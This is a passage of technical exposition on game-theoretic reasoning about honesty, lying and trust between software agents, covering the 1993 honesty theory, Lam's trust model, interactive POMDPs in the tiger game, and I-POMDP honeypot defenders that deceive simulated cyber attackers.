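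A lie needs one more step, since the hearer may see through it. Lam (2004), in *Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments*, describes the 1993 rule: the sender works out what the hearer would do if it believed the lie and if it did not, and lies only if that promises more than honesty. If *b* is the probability of being believed, the expected utility of sending is

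*b* · (payoff if believed) + (1 − *b*) · (payoff if not believed).

The hearer asks whether a rational sender would have sent this message if it were false. If not, the hearer can believe it. Four examples from the 1993 theory show how much the hearer can learn from this test, and simplified payoffs are enough to reproduce them.

### A report that nobody would invent

Suppose robot 1 is busy with a job worth 3 to it. It also knows of a goal that robot 2 cannot see, and it would gain another 2 if robot 2 went there. Robot 1's payoffs are as follows.

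| | Robot 2 goes to look | Robot 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal exists** | 5 | 3 |
| **The goal does not exist** | 3 | 3 |

If the goal exists, telling robot 2 about it raises robot 1's payoff by 2, from 3 to 5. If it does not exist, robot 1 gets 3 whether or not it sends robot 2 to look for it. Lying therefore gains robot 1 nothing, and lowers its payoff if sending a message carries any penalty. Robot 2 can do the same calculation, so it believes the report.

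Robot 2 needs to know robot 1's payoffs here, but nothing about its character. If robot 1 secretly gained 1 from having robot 2 out of the way, both figures in the left-hand column would rise by 1. Robot 1 would then do better by inventing a goal, and robot 2 would be wrong to trust an identical report.

### A lie that pays whether or not the hearer believes it

Now suppose there is one job to do. It is worth 10 to each robot, whichever of them does it, but doing it costs 6. Each robot's own payoffs are

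| | The other does the job | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Do the job** | 4 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 |

Robot 1 has no information about robot 2, so it gives robot 2's two actions equal probabilities. Waiting is then worth 5 and doing the job is worth 4, so robot 1 plans to wait.

Before it does so, it falsely tells robot 2 that it has found a much better goal elsewhere. If robot 2 believes the message, it expects robot 1 to leave and does the job itself, because 4 is better than 0. If robot 2 does not believe the message, it concludes that robot 1 is trying to get out of the job and will wait, so it still does the job. Robot 1 gets 10 in both cases, so its expected payoff rises from 5 to 10 regardless of how likely robot 2 is to believe the message.

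Without a message, both robots would actually have got 0, not the 5 that robot 1 expected from waiting. Robot 2 has the same payoffs and would also have expected 5, so both would have waited and neither would have done the job. Compared with that outcome, the lie gains 10 units for robot 1, twice what the formula gives. It also leaves robot 2 better off, with 4.

The formula measures a change in the sender's expectations, so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the sender's initial prediction. Here that prediction depends on how deeply robot 1 reasons.

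| Robot 1's depth | Expects robot 2 to | If silent, robot 1 | Expects to get | Value of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | do either, with equal probabilities | waits | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | wait | does the job | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | do the job | waits | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | wait | does the job | 4 | 6 |

At depth 2, robot 1 sends no message because it is already certain that robot 2 will do the job. If robot 2 is actually at depth 0, both wait and get nothing, although one message would have prevented this. Another starting point is the equilibrium in which both robots randomise. Each then does the job with probability 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 4, and 36 per cent of the time neither does it.

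The lie seems to work by making robot 2 expect that robot 1 will not do the job, rather than by giving it information about the world, since robot 2 does the same thing whether or not it believes in the invented goal. If it disbelieves the goal, it isn't deceived, because it ends up with no false belief. An honest "I am going to wait" could have the same effect. If robot 2 accepts it, robot 2 does the job, and robot 1 then has every reason to wait as it said it would. The message settles who acts, but this depends on only one robot speaking. If both announce imaginary goals at the same moment, each can again end up waiting for the other.

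Agents can coordinate by saying what they intend to do. Suppose there are two crates, each too heavy for one robot, and lifting either is worth 5 to each robot. If robot 1 has no idea which crate robot 2 will choose, going to either is worth 2.5 on average. If robot 1 says which crate it is going to, robot 2 goes there too and each gets 5, so the message is worth 2.5. Robot 2 can safely believe the message because robot 1 would get nothing by naming one crate and going to the other.

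### When the reasoning goes in circles

Whether to believe a message has no stable answer if the sender would gain from a lie that is believed and lose from one that isn't. Suppose both robots want the same goal, which is worth 10, and a robot loses 2 by travelling to it. Robot 2 takes the goal if both turn up, so robot 1 would normally stay at home and get 0. But robot 1 could send a message, losing 1 by doing so, that tells robot 2 about a richer goal only robot 2 can reach.

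| | Robot 1 says nothing | Robot 2 believes the message | Robot 2 does not believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The richer goal exists** | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| **Robot 1 invented it** | 0 | 7 | −1 |

If robot 2 will believe the message, robot 1 gains 7 by inventing the goal, so robot 2 should not believe it. But if robot 2 will not believe it, robot 1 loses 1 by lying. A rational robot 1 would then not have sent a false message, so robot 2 should believe it after all. The answer changes with every further level of reasoning, as it did for the drivers on the narrow road. By the formula, sending the false message is worth 7*b* − (1 − *b*) = 8*b* − 1, which is positive if *b* is above 1/8, but the reasoning never settles on a value for *b*.

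Reasoning more deeply cannot help, because the two rows of the table are identical. An honest robot 1 has the same reasons to send the message as a dishonest one, so the message is not evidence either way and, by Bayes' rule, robot 2's probability that such a goal exists stays at *q*. If the richer goal would be worth 20 and also cost 2 to reach, trying for it is worth 20*q* − 2 to robot 2, against 8 for the goal it knows about, so it should go if *q* is above 0.5. In the example of the report that nobody would invent, the report was credible because the rows differed.

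In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages have no value at all. With typical payoffs, robot 1's listed first, the matrix is

| | Robot 2 cooperates | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Robot 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Robot 2 does better by defecting whatever it expects robot 1 to do. If robot 1 promises to cooperate and robot 2 believes the promise, robot 2 defects to get a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If robot 2 doesn't believe the promise, it defects to get 1 instead of 0. Robot 1 therefore expects a payoff of 1 both before and after sending the message. This holds for a single round in which both robots know the payoffs. Over repeated rounds, a broken promise could reduce robot 1's later payoffs.

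### Choosing what to say

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001) look at which true messages are worth sending and mostly set lying aside. They distinguish modelling messages, which change what the hearer believes about the world or the other agents, from intentional messages, which announce what the sender currently plans to do. They assume intentional messages are truthful. They also count only a message's immediate effects, so they leave out any later benefit from a good reputation.

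For the two scouting robots, "There is an observation point P2 behind the trees" is a modelling message. It makes robot 1 certain that robot 2 will go to P2, which lets robot 1 go to P1 and raises its expected payoff from 2 to 5, so the message is worth 3. The message would also pass the 1993 test for honesty, because robot 1 would have no reason to invent P2. If P2 did not exist, robot 1 would get 1 from going to P1 whether robot 2 stayed put or went to search behind the trees.

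If the message gets through with probability *p*, going to P1 is worth 1.4 + 3.6*p*. If *p* is above 1/6, this is better than the 2 that robot 1 can get at P2, and the message is worth 3.6*p* − 0.6. The same calculation applies if *p* is the probability that robot 2 believes the message, provided that robot 2 carries on as before when it does not, so the message can be useful even if robot 2 will probably not believe it.

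The intentional message "I will observe from P2" is worth only 1 here, because robot 2 mainly lacks knowledge of P2. In another version, robot 2 can see both points, but robot 1 is camouflaged as a bush and has a 50% chance of fooling robot 2. Robot 2 may also have solar panels that it could recharge at P1. A message from robot 1 that it will observe from P1 is now worth 2, and a message that it is not a bush is worth 0.5.

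A truthful message can do harm even between cooperating robots. Suppose robot 2 reports over a bad radio link that it can see P2, and robot 1 receives the report. If robot 2 thinks the report had less than a 1/6 chance of arriving, it still expects to find robot 1 at P2, so it either goes to P1 or stays put. Robot 1's best choice is then P2, which is worth 3. An acknowledgement that was sure to arrive would send robot 2 to P2 and raise robot 1's payoff to 5. But if the acknowledgement arrives only with probability *p*, robot 1 no longer knows which plan robot 2 is following, and it can expect 1 + 4*p* at P1 or 3 − *p* at P2. Both are below 3 when *p* is between 0 and 0.5, so robot 1 would do better not to send it.

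Questions are hard to explain in this approach, because a selfish agent has no reason to answer one just because another agent wants to know. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suggest treating a question as an admission of ignorance. Suppose there is only one tree, and robot 1 is 99 per cent sure that robot 2 can see past it. Telling robot 2 about P2 would raise robot 1's expected payoff by only 0.04, less than the 0.1 deducted for sending a message. If robot 2 then says that it can't see past the tree, robot 1's expected payoff falls from 4.96 to 2. Telling robot 2 about P2 would now raise that payoff by 3, or 2.9 after the deduction, so robot 1 answers out of self-interest.

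Robot 2 can calculate whether to ask if there is a second point behind the tree. It puts the chance at 0.4, values the point at 2, and subtracts 1 for the trip. Going without asking is worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. Asking first is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3, because robot 2 subtracts 0.1 for asking but then makes the trip only if the point exists. A selfish agent has reason to obey orders in even fewer cases. For example, it should obey "Duck!" without thinking if working out the best response itself would take too long.

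### People and RMM choosing messages

To see whether people value messages similarly, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee gave 32 graduate students four air-defence problems, each with two missiles and two batteries. The students spoke for one battery and chose among six options: announcing either target, describing either missile, describing their own interceptors, or sending nothing.

| Situation | Best choice according to RMM | Value | Students who put it first |
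|---|---|---|---|
| Missile A has a much larger warhead but is further away | "I'll intercept A" | 7.31 | 24 |
| Bad weather probably hides missile B from the partner | Report B's position and size | 3.64 | 22 |
| The partner may have no short-range interceptors left | "I'll intercept B" | 2.63 | 27 |
| Each battery's target is obvious | No message gains anything | 0 | no clear favourite |

Nine students responded to the bad weather by announcing that they would shoot down B themselves. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee think these students doubted that the partner could hit a missile it had only been told about, even though the rules allowed this. When no message was useful, the students still slightly preferred to send one. The researchers suggest that people may talk to maintain a social bond. The agreement in the other cases is encouraging, although choosing from six messages is much easier than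 deciding what to say.

The researchers also let the batteries communicate in the seven-missile game that Noh and Gmytrasiewicz had used. One battery could send one message before each of the three salvos. With both batteries fully working, the average expected damage was

| Team | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two RMM batteries | 717 | 652 |
| One RMM battery, one human operator | 797 | 718 |
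| Two human operators | 800 | 710 |

Messages helped the human teams most. Two people who could send messages did about as well as two RMM batteries that could not communicate. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the teams that included people played only 20 runs each, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Two individual runs show how accurate the formula was. In one, where the missiles were scattered, the RMM team valued its three messages at about 92 in total, and they reduced the damage by 91.8. In the other, where the missiles were bunched in front of one battery, the team valued its messages at 247, but they reduced the damage by 356. Without messages, both batteries fired at the same missile in the last salvo. As with the two waiting robots, the formula undervalued messages when sending none turned out worse than the agents expected.

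### Judging the sender by its record

Lam studied settings in which agents sometimes gain by cooperating and sometimes by lying. In one example, robot 2 is about to pursue a goal that will give it a payoff of 6. Robot 1 truthfully tells robot 2 about a better goal, because robot 1's payoff will rise from 5 to 8 if robot 2 is out of the way. Robot 3 wants the better goal for itself, so it tells robot 2 about an imaginary one. Robot 2 has to compare the two messages.

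| Robot 2 follows | Payoff if the message is true | Payoff if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1's message | 18 | −2 |
| Robot 3's message | 20 | −4 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 |

If robot 2 thinks each message is equally likely to be true or false, following either is worth 8. Considering the senders' motives doesn't help much. Robot 3 would send its message if it were false, but so would robot 1, which wants robot 2 to go elsewhere whether or not the better goal exists.

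An estimate of each sender's reliability would help robot 2 decide. If *t* is the probability that a sender's message is true, following robot 1 is worth 20*t* − 2 and following robot 3 is worth 24*t* − 4. Robot 2 should ignore robot 1 if *t* is below 0.4 and robot 3 if *t* is below about 0.42. Having caught robot 3 lying once or twice could easily be enough reason to ignore it.

Lam believes that the 1993 theory leaves agents vulnerable to lies that promise a lot, because it relies only on expected utility. This criticism is fair for a hearer that looks only at what a message offers, but less so for one that considers what the sender stands to gain, as in the 1993 examples. The second kind of hearer is at risk mainly when it is wrong about the sender's payoffs, or when honest and dishonest senders have the same motives.

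Lam's trust model adds the sender's record. The hearer keeps an impression of each sender, from −1 to 1, which rises with the number of truths the sender has told and the benefit they brought, and falls with the losses its lies caused. The model uses both the number of truths and the size of the benefits and losses because a sender could tell nine small truths to prepare for one very costly lie, or tell one truth worth 100 and then nine lies that cost 90 in total. Lam treats the second pattern as a strategy, so the sender gets a negative impression despite the net benefit.

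The hearer also collects other agents' impressions, which make up the sender's reputation. In Lam's example formula, trustworthiness is

*t* = *r* · (impression + reputation) / 2,

where *r* is the hearer's appetite for risk, from 0 to 1, and *t* is now a score that can be negative. The hearer combines *t* with the payoff *u* that the message promises to get the message's persuasiveness. For a hearer with *r* = 0.5, this is (*t* + *u*)/2. More cautious hearers give more weight to trustworthiness, and bolder ones to the payoff. The hearer believes the message if its persuasiveness exceeds a threshold that Lam calls stubbornness.

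Suppose robot 2 has *r* = 0.5 and a stubbornness of 0.4. Its impression of the sender is 0.6 and the sender's reputation is 0.2. These average 0.4, so *t* = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A message that promises 0.8 then has a persuasiveness of 0.5, which is above robot 2's stubbornness, so robot 2 believes it. If the message turns out to be a lie and robot 2's impression of the sender falls to −0.6, *t* falls to −0.1. The same message then has a persuasiveness of 0.35, which is below robot 2's stubbornness, so robot 2 ignores it.

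Lam intends cautious hearers to trust less, but because the formula for *t* multiplies by *r*, they trust a sender with a bad record more than bold hearers do. With an average of −0.4, a cautious hearer (*r* = 0.2) gives the sender −0.08, while a bold one (*r* = 0.8) gives it −0.32.

Senders use the same model in reverse. They track how easily each hearer has been fooled in the past, combine this with what they would gain from the lie, and lie if the result exceeds a threshold called sincerity. Lam compared the models in simulated games of 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 games.

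| Model | Average gain as hearer | Average gain as sender |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 1,980 | 1,868 |
| Lam's trust and honesty model | 1,502 | 1,230 |
| REGRET, an earlier reputation model | 521 | 501 |
| Mui and colleagues' reputation model | 499 | 540 |

Hearers that always chose the highest promised payoff lost 812, more than those that chose at random. Senders that always lied lost 1,769. Senders that always told the truth gained 616, about half as much as those that lied selectively.

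Part of Lam's advantage comes from tuning. The hearers using Lam's model had a risk appetite of 0.2 and a negative stubbornness, the best of 66 combinations in a separate test. The other models kept their published settings, or used a threshold of 0.5 where none had been published. With other settings, some hearers using Lam's model lost utility.

Lam addressed this problem by letting the settings adapt. A hearer that has been cheated becomes more cautious and more stubborn. It relaxes again after 10 rounds in which it believed either no messages or only true ones. Adaptive hearers did nearly as well as the best fixed ones, whatever their initial settings. Lam and Leung (2006) published this version as *A Trust/Honesty Model with Adaptive Strategy for Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments*.

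### Wrong reports from honest speakers

Lam's hearer counts a message that turns out wrong as a lie, but the speaker may have made a mistake or may judge things by different standards. Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle (2007), in *Honesty and trust revisited*, argue that most trust models make the same assumption. If one agent reports a certain quality of service and another experiences something different, the models treat the difference as a sign of dishonesty. Gómez and colleagues propose using the difference to predict what will happen next time.

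Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle (2008), in *A cognitive trust and reputation model for the ART testbed*, set out the method for agents that advertise their own services. All qualities lie between 0 and 1. The hearer predicts

expected quality = advertised quality + average of (experienced − advertised quality) so far,

with less weight on older experiences and any result outside the range moved to the nearest limit. Suppose a seller advertised 0.9 and delivered 0.6, then advertised 0.8 and delivered 0.5. The average difference is −0.3. If the seller now advertises 0.7, the hearer expects 0.4. It does not need to know whether the seller is lying, is too optimistic or simply has different taste.

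The hearer's confidence in this prediction grows with the number of past dealings and falls if the difference varies a lot. A liar who always exaggerates by the same amount can therefore be more useful than an honest speaker whose mistakes are unpredictable. The approach suits goods such as books and films, where two honest people can disagree about quality. One program based on it won the first Spanish competition for trust models in 2006, and another won a combined game against entrants from the 2006 and 2007 competitions. Gómez and colleagues claim an advantage only under certain conditions, such as changing markets.

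This kind of correction treats the speaker like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. This sub-intentional model works as long as the speaker doesn't react to it, and a reviewer with unusual taste has no reason to. But a dishonest seller who notices that buyers subtract 0.3 can advertise 1.0 for a service worth 0.4. The buyer then expects 0.7 and is disappointed again. Giving more weight to recent experience helps the buyer catch up, but only after the loss. To anticipate the change, the buyer would have to model what the seller has learned about the buyer from their earlier dealings.

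## The tiger game: nested beliefs that change over time

An agent whose partner is learning has to revise its model of that partner at every step and plan ahead knowing that its own beliefs and its partner's will keep changing. Researchers have worked out how to do this mainly on a small game with two doors and a tiger.

### One player

A player called Ida faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. On each turn she can open a door or listen. She gains 10 points for finding the gold, loses 100 for finding the tiger and loses 1 for listening. When she listens, she hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Once anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game goes on.

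*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses this game to introduce the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and payoffs, how likely each action is to change the state, and how likely each observation is in each state. Ida never sees the state, but she doesn't need to remember every growl, because the probability *p* that the tiger is on the left sums up everything she has heard.

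Opening the right-hand door is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100, which is better than listening if *p* is above 0.9. One growl from the left raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.85, where opening the door is still worth −6.5. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.97, where opening is worth 6.7.

Listening never pays for itself on the turn when Ida does it, so she has to look ahead. The value of a belief *b* is

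*U*(*b*) = max over actions of [expected payoff now + γ · Σ P(*o*) · *U*(*b* after *o*)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations *o*, and γ is a discount on later payoffs (1 in the examples below). Ida can solve this backwards from the last turn. With two turns left and no information, she can do no better than listen twice and lose 2. With three turns, she listens twice and opens a door only if both growls came from the same side. They do so with probability 0.745, and the plan is worth 2.72.

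### A second player

Now Jon joins the game, with the same options and payoffs. In this version neither player's payoff depends on what the other does. But if Jon opens a door, the tiger moves, and what Ida has heard so far is no longer useful. She can listen for whether he has opened one. She hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, and what she hears is correct 90 per cent of the time.

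At depth 0, Ida treats Jon as noise. Suppose she considers every value of his *p* equally likely, and he opens a door when he is more than 90 per cent sure. From her point of view, he then opens each door with probability 0.1. She can add this to an ordinary POMDP as a fixed 20 per cent chance that the tiger moves on any turn. Two growls from the left now take her belief only to 0.95, and her three-turn plan is worth 1.03 instead of 2.72.

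But a fixed 20 per cent describes Jon poorly, because he is sure to listen when he has heard nothing and may be about to open a door when he has heard two matching growls. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) therefore makes Jon part of the state. Ida's belief now covers pairs (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the tiger's position and *m* is a model of Jon. The model can be intentional or sub-intentional. An intentional model is a type, which consists of Jon's current belief and a "frame" that holds everything else about him, such as his payoffs, his hearing and how far ahead he plans.

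The method assumes that Ida cannot see Jon's beliefs and can influence them only by doing something he can observe. The nesting starts from types that are ordinary POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call these level 0, so their levels match the scale of depth used here.

Other researchers have extended POMDPs to teams by computing one joint plan centrally and giving each member its part. This requires that all members have the same payoffs and that one designer controls them. An I-POMDP is written from one agent's point of view and can be used with strangers.

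### One round of the nested update

After each turn, Ida computes her new belief as

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · P(*a* | *m*) · P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · P(*o*ⱼ | *s*′, *a*) · P(*o*ᵢ | *s*′, *a*),

where *a* is Jon's action, *o*ⱼ is what Jon hears and *o*ᵢ is what Ida hears. The sum runs over every combination that would leave Jon with the model *m*′, and the sign ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 1.

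Suppose neither player knows anything about the tiger, and Ida knows that Jon doesn't. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak.

She begins by solving Jon's problem. At *p* = 0.5 his best action is to listen, so the tiger has stayed where it was. Next she works out what he may have heard. If the tiger is on the left, he heard a growl from the left with probability 0.85. She then updates her model of his belief, in which the probability that the tiger is on the left is now either 0.85 or 0.15. Finally, she weights each possibility by how well it explains what she heard.

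| Tiger | Jon's probability for "left" | Ida's prediction | Chance of the growl she heard | Ida's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.1275 |

The silence is equally likely in all four rows, so it does not change their relative probabilities. Adding up the first two rows gives Ida a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the same as if she were alone. She can now also estimate Jon's belief. Although she has had no contact with him, she is 74.5 per cent sure that he too thinks the tiger is on the left, because the growl she heard is evidence about the growl he heard from the same tiger.

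If the same thing happens again, she thinks the probability is 0.70 that Jon is 97 per cent sure of "left", 0.26 that he has heard one growl from each side, and 0.04 that he is 97 per cent sure of "right".

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also worked through the harder case in which Ida starts with no idea what Jon believes. After one growl from the left and no creak, with two turns to go, she predicts that he will listen with probability 0.966, open the right-hand door with probability 0.025 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.009. The noise model still gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Part of the improvement comes from knowing that a player with two turns left has more reason to listen again than one on his last turn.

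The two methods had the same value in a one-turn game, but the I-POMDP was better for two turns and better still for three. Even so, its value in the three-turn game was lower than that of having no partner. These calculations assume that Jon is one of the types Ida considers, so they show the value of good modelling when her list of types is right.

### A bystander, a friend and a rival

Even a partner who is indifferent to Ida can change her best action. Suppose both players have heard two rounds of growls, both of Ida's came from the left, and two turns remain. If she were alone, opening the right-hand door now and listening on the last turn would be worth 5.7. Listening once more and then opening the door if she hears a third growl from the left would be worth 6.6, so she should wait. But if she knows that Jon looks only one turn ahead and opens a door as soon as he is more than 90 per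 cent sure, there is a 74.5 per cent chance that he is about to move the tiger. Waiting is then worth at most 0.2, so she should open the right-hand door immediately.

If Jon is a friend, what he does also affects her payoff directly. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, uses these payoffs for a cooperative version of the game:

| What the players do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
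| Both open the door with the gold | 20 |
| One opens the door with the gold, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the door with the tiger | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the door with the tiger, the other listens | −101 |

If Ida expects Jon to listen, she should still open the right-hand door only when *p* is above 0.9. If she expects him to open a door, she should open the same one, whatever she believes about the tiger. Even if she were certain that the tiger was behind that door, her payoff would be −50 for joining him and −101 for listening.

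When she is unsure what Jon will do, her best action depends on both her belief about the tiger and her belief about him. Suppose *p* is 0.94, Jon will either listen or open the left-hand door, and she learns nothing new about the tiger from his choice. She should open the right-hand door if the chance that he opens the left-hand one is below 0.44. Between 0.44 and about 0.66 she should listen, and above that she should open the left-hand door too, even though she thinks the tiger is behind it.

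Now suppose that Jon is Ida's rival. They have their original payoffs, but she also loses 20 if he gets the gold and she does not. If she expects him to open the right-hand door, listening is worth −1 − 20*p* to her, and opening that door is still worth 110*p* − 100. She should now open it if *p* is above 0.76, so she should sometimes take a risk that she would decline if he were a bystander.

| Jon is | Ida opens the right-hand door, if she expects him to listen, when *p* is above | If she expects him to open the right-hand door |
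|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A friend | 0.9 | always |
| A rival | 0.9 | 0.76 |

The table covers a single turn, so it leaves out the effect of the tiger moving.

### Messages from friends and foes

Gmytrasiewicz's 2020 paper adds messages to the I-POMDP. A message is a statement of probabilities, such as "the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6", and the sender can lie. Sending a message is an action, which the sender chooses by its expected utility, as in the 1993 theory of honesty. The listener treats the message as an observation, and its value depends on how well informed and how sincere the sender is.

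The measure of sincerity is the probability that a speaker of a given type would send this message. One version of the theory assumes that the speaker always picks the best option. A looser version gives each combination of message *m* and action *a* the probability

P(*m*, *a* | type) = exp[λ*U*(*m*, *a*)] / Σ exp[λ*U*],

where *U* is its expected utility to the speaker and the sum covers all the combinations. A larger λ makes the best option more likely, as a larger *k* did in the third version of RMM.

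In the worked example, Ida and Jon are friends, both know it, and each hears correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Without messages, Ida needs seven growls from the left in a row to reach a probability of 0.94, which she does at the eighth step. If each player also reports their belief after every growl, and both keep hearing growls from the left, she reaches it at the fifth step, when she has the evidence of four growls of her own and, through Jon's messages, three of his.

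She cannot treat everything he reports as new evidence, because part of it came from her. At the fourth step he tells her that his probability is 0.77, which he based on two growls he heard and one she had told him about. If she counted this as three new growls, she would reach 0.94 a step too early. She has kept track of what he learned from her, so the nested update gives her 0.88 instead.

Now suppose Ida suspects that Jon is not a friend. Let *f* be the probability that he is a friend who truthfully reports which side his last growl came from, and suppose that a foe reports the opposite. If he reports "left", the odds that the tiger is on the left are multiplied by

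(0.4 + 0.2*f*) / (0.6 − 0.2*f*).

When *f* is 1, this is 1.5, and the message is as informative as a growl. When *f* is 0.8, it is 1.27. At 0.5 it is 1, and she should ignore the message. Below 0.5 she should lean towards the opposite of what he tells her. If she is certain he is a liar, she learns as much from his message as she would if she were certain he is a friend. A foe who foresees this will no longer lie every time, which leads back to the circular reasoning about whether to believe a message.

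Ida can also learn about *f* by comparing his reports with what she hears. Two honest players who each hear correctly 60 per cent of the time still disagree in 48 per cent of cases, while a foe's reports contradict what she hears in 52 per cent. One contradiction is therefore very weak evidence that he is a foe. Starting from *f* = 0.8, it would take 18 contradictions in a row, each about a new position of the tiger, to bring *f* below 0.5. If both players heard correctly 85 per cent of the time, two would be enough, because what Ida hears would be a better check on his reports.

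*How to Do Things with Words* treats this case only briefly, noting that a foe has most reason to lie when he models Ida as a literal listener, who takes every message at face value. She can protect herself by reasoning more deeply than he does and by planning further ahead. In another example, a friend called Joe tells you as a prank that it is 45°F outside when it is 60°F, and you go out in a warm coat. You have some reason to trust Joe if you will meet him again, because he has to weigh the joke against the risk that you will take revenge and never believe him again. Otherwise, it is safer to check the temperature yourself.

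In *Telling Friend from Foe*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021) used Bayes' rule to model sincerity and deception. UIC Engineering's *Modeling deception*, an account of Gmytrasiewicz's research from his own university, describes a listener that weighs each message against its own observations and physical actions, the messages it has sent, and what it knows about the speaker's sincerity.

A literal listener has no model of the speaker, so it cannot reason about why someone would send a message. In the 2020 paper, it takes a weighted average of its own belief and the message. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, let such a listener learn how far to rely on messages by counting those it has received in each state. If "left" had arrived in 12 of 20 rounds with the tiger on the left and 8 of 20 with it on the right, the next "left"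 would multiply the odds that the tiger is on the left by 1.5. This works for both honest speakers and habitual liars, but, like subtracting a seller's usual exaggeration, it can fail if the speaker notices and changes habits.

### A defender that places decoys

Computer security researchers have used the I-POMDP to deceive intruders. Defenders attract intruders with honeypots, which are computers with nothing of value on them. An ordinary honeypot records what an intruder does but reveals little about what the intruder wants. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2021), in *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs*, built a defender that places and removes decoys during the attack to learn the intruder's goal.

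The defender considers three types of attacker. One wants to steal private data, another wants to tamper with data that a business needs to operate, and the third wants a lasting foothold with full control of the machine. Eleven variables describe the machine, such as whether it holds decoy files and what privileges the attacker has, which makes 4,608 states. The defender is at depth 1 and its attackers are at depth 0, so the attackers don't suspect deception.

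An attacker who finds the wrong kind of data may become suspicious and leave, so the defender has to guess the attacker's type before committing to a set of decoys. In one run, the defender thought the attacker wanted to tamper with data, so it put out decoys to match. Later observations pointed to a thief, and the defender replaced the decoys with fake private files before the attacker noticed the mismatch.

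The researchers ran 30 simulated trials with randomly chosen attackers, and compared the defender with two common ways of running a honeypot.

| Defender | Average steps before the attacker left | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Places decoys according to its I-POMDP | 5.81 | 9 |
| Watches and places no decoys | 4.42 | 7 |
| Puts out every decoy and weakness at the start | 2.93 | 6 |

The extra steps helped the defender recognise what the attacker wanted, and its belief often settled on the correct type within six steps. Repeated searches for files ruled out the attacker who wanted a foothold, and whether the attacker finally copied or changed the data distinguished the other two types. With no decoys, the defender had only noisy system logs, and attackers left before it could form an accurate belief. The defender saw clearly what attackers touched when every decoy was in place, but many attackers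 found contradictory files and quit.

Shinde and colleagues then ran the system on a real machine, with working exploits. The defender again kept attackers engaged for longer and identified them better than the alternatives did, although it was slightly less certain because the logs were noisier.

In both tests, the attackers were programs following the plans that the defender's own model predicted, so the true type was always on the defender's list. When the researchers instead made the attacker believe there was a 10 per cent chance of decoys, it often left quickly. This happened even though the defender was now at depth 2 and its model included the attacker's suspicion, so modelling a target's doubts does not necessarily allow a deceiver to remove them.

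### Attackers who misjudge the defender

Human intruders don't always reason by Bayes' rule. *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* (Shinde and Doshi, 2024) gives simulated attackers two biases. One is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The other is confirmation bias, which here means giving too little weight to evidence against what one already believes.

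Suppose an attacker thinks a defender is equally likely to be active or passive. An active defender would fight back on an important machine and do nothing on a honeypot. A passive defender would do nothing on either. The attacker is on a honeypot, and the defender does nothing. If the attacker is rational and knows that the machine is a honeypot, the probabilities stay at 0.5, because both kinds of defender would do nothing there.

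A biased attacker does not distinguish between the two kinds of machine, so it expects an active defender to do nothing half the time and a passive one to do nothing all the time. If it sees the defender do nothing, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability that the defender is passive from 1/2 to 2/3. The arithmetic is correct, and the error comes from ignoring which kind of machine is involved.

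Later the defender plants a decoy, which shows that it is active. Correct updating would raise the attacker's probability that the defender is active from about 0.33 to 0.74. Shinde and Doshi represent confirmation bias by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power that gets smaller the more the observation conflicts with the attacker's expectations. With this bias, the probability rises only to 0.60.

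Each kind of attacker faced a defender at depth 3, which modelled attackers at depth 2, in 100 simulations. Rational attackers stayed for an average of 2.37 steps and used 1.19 different techniques. Attackers with both biases stayed for 6.26 steps and used four different techniques, so the defender saw much more of what they could do.

This difference does not isolate the effect of bias, because the biased attackers also could not represent the possibility that they were on a honeypot. Rational attackers could, and they left as soon as they recognised one. Most of the difference may come from that missing possibility, which would also keep a perfectly logical attacker in place. The simulations also cannot show how many real intruders have this bias, though Shinde and Doshi cite an exercise in which researchers found confirmation bias in human participants.

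### The cost of keeping track

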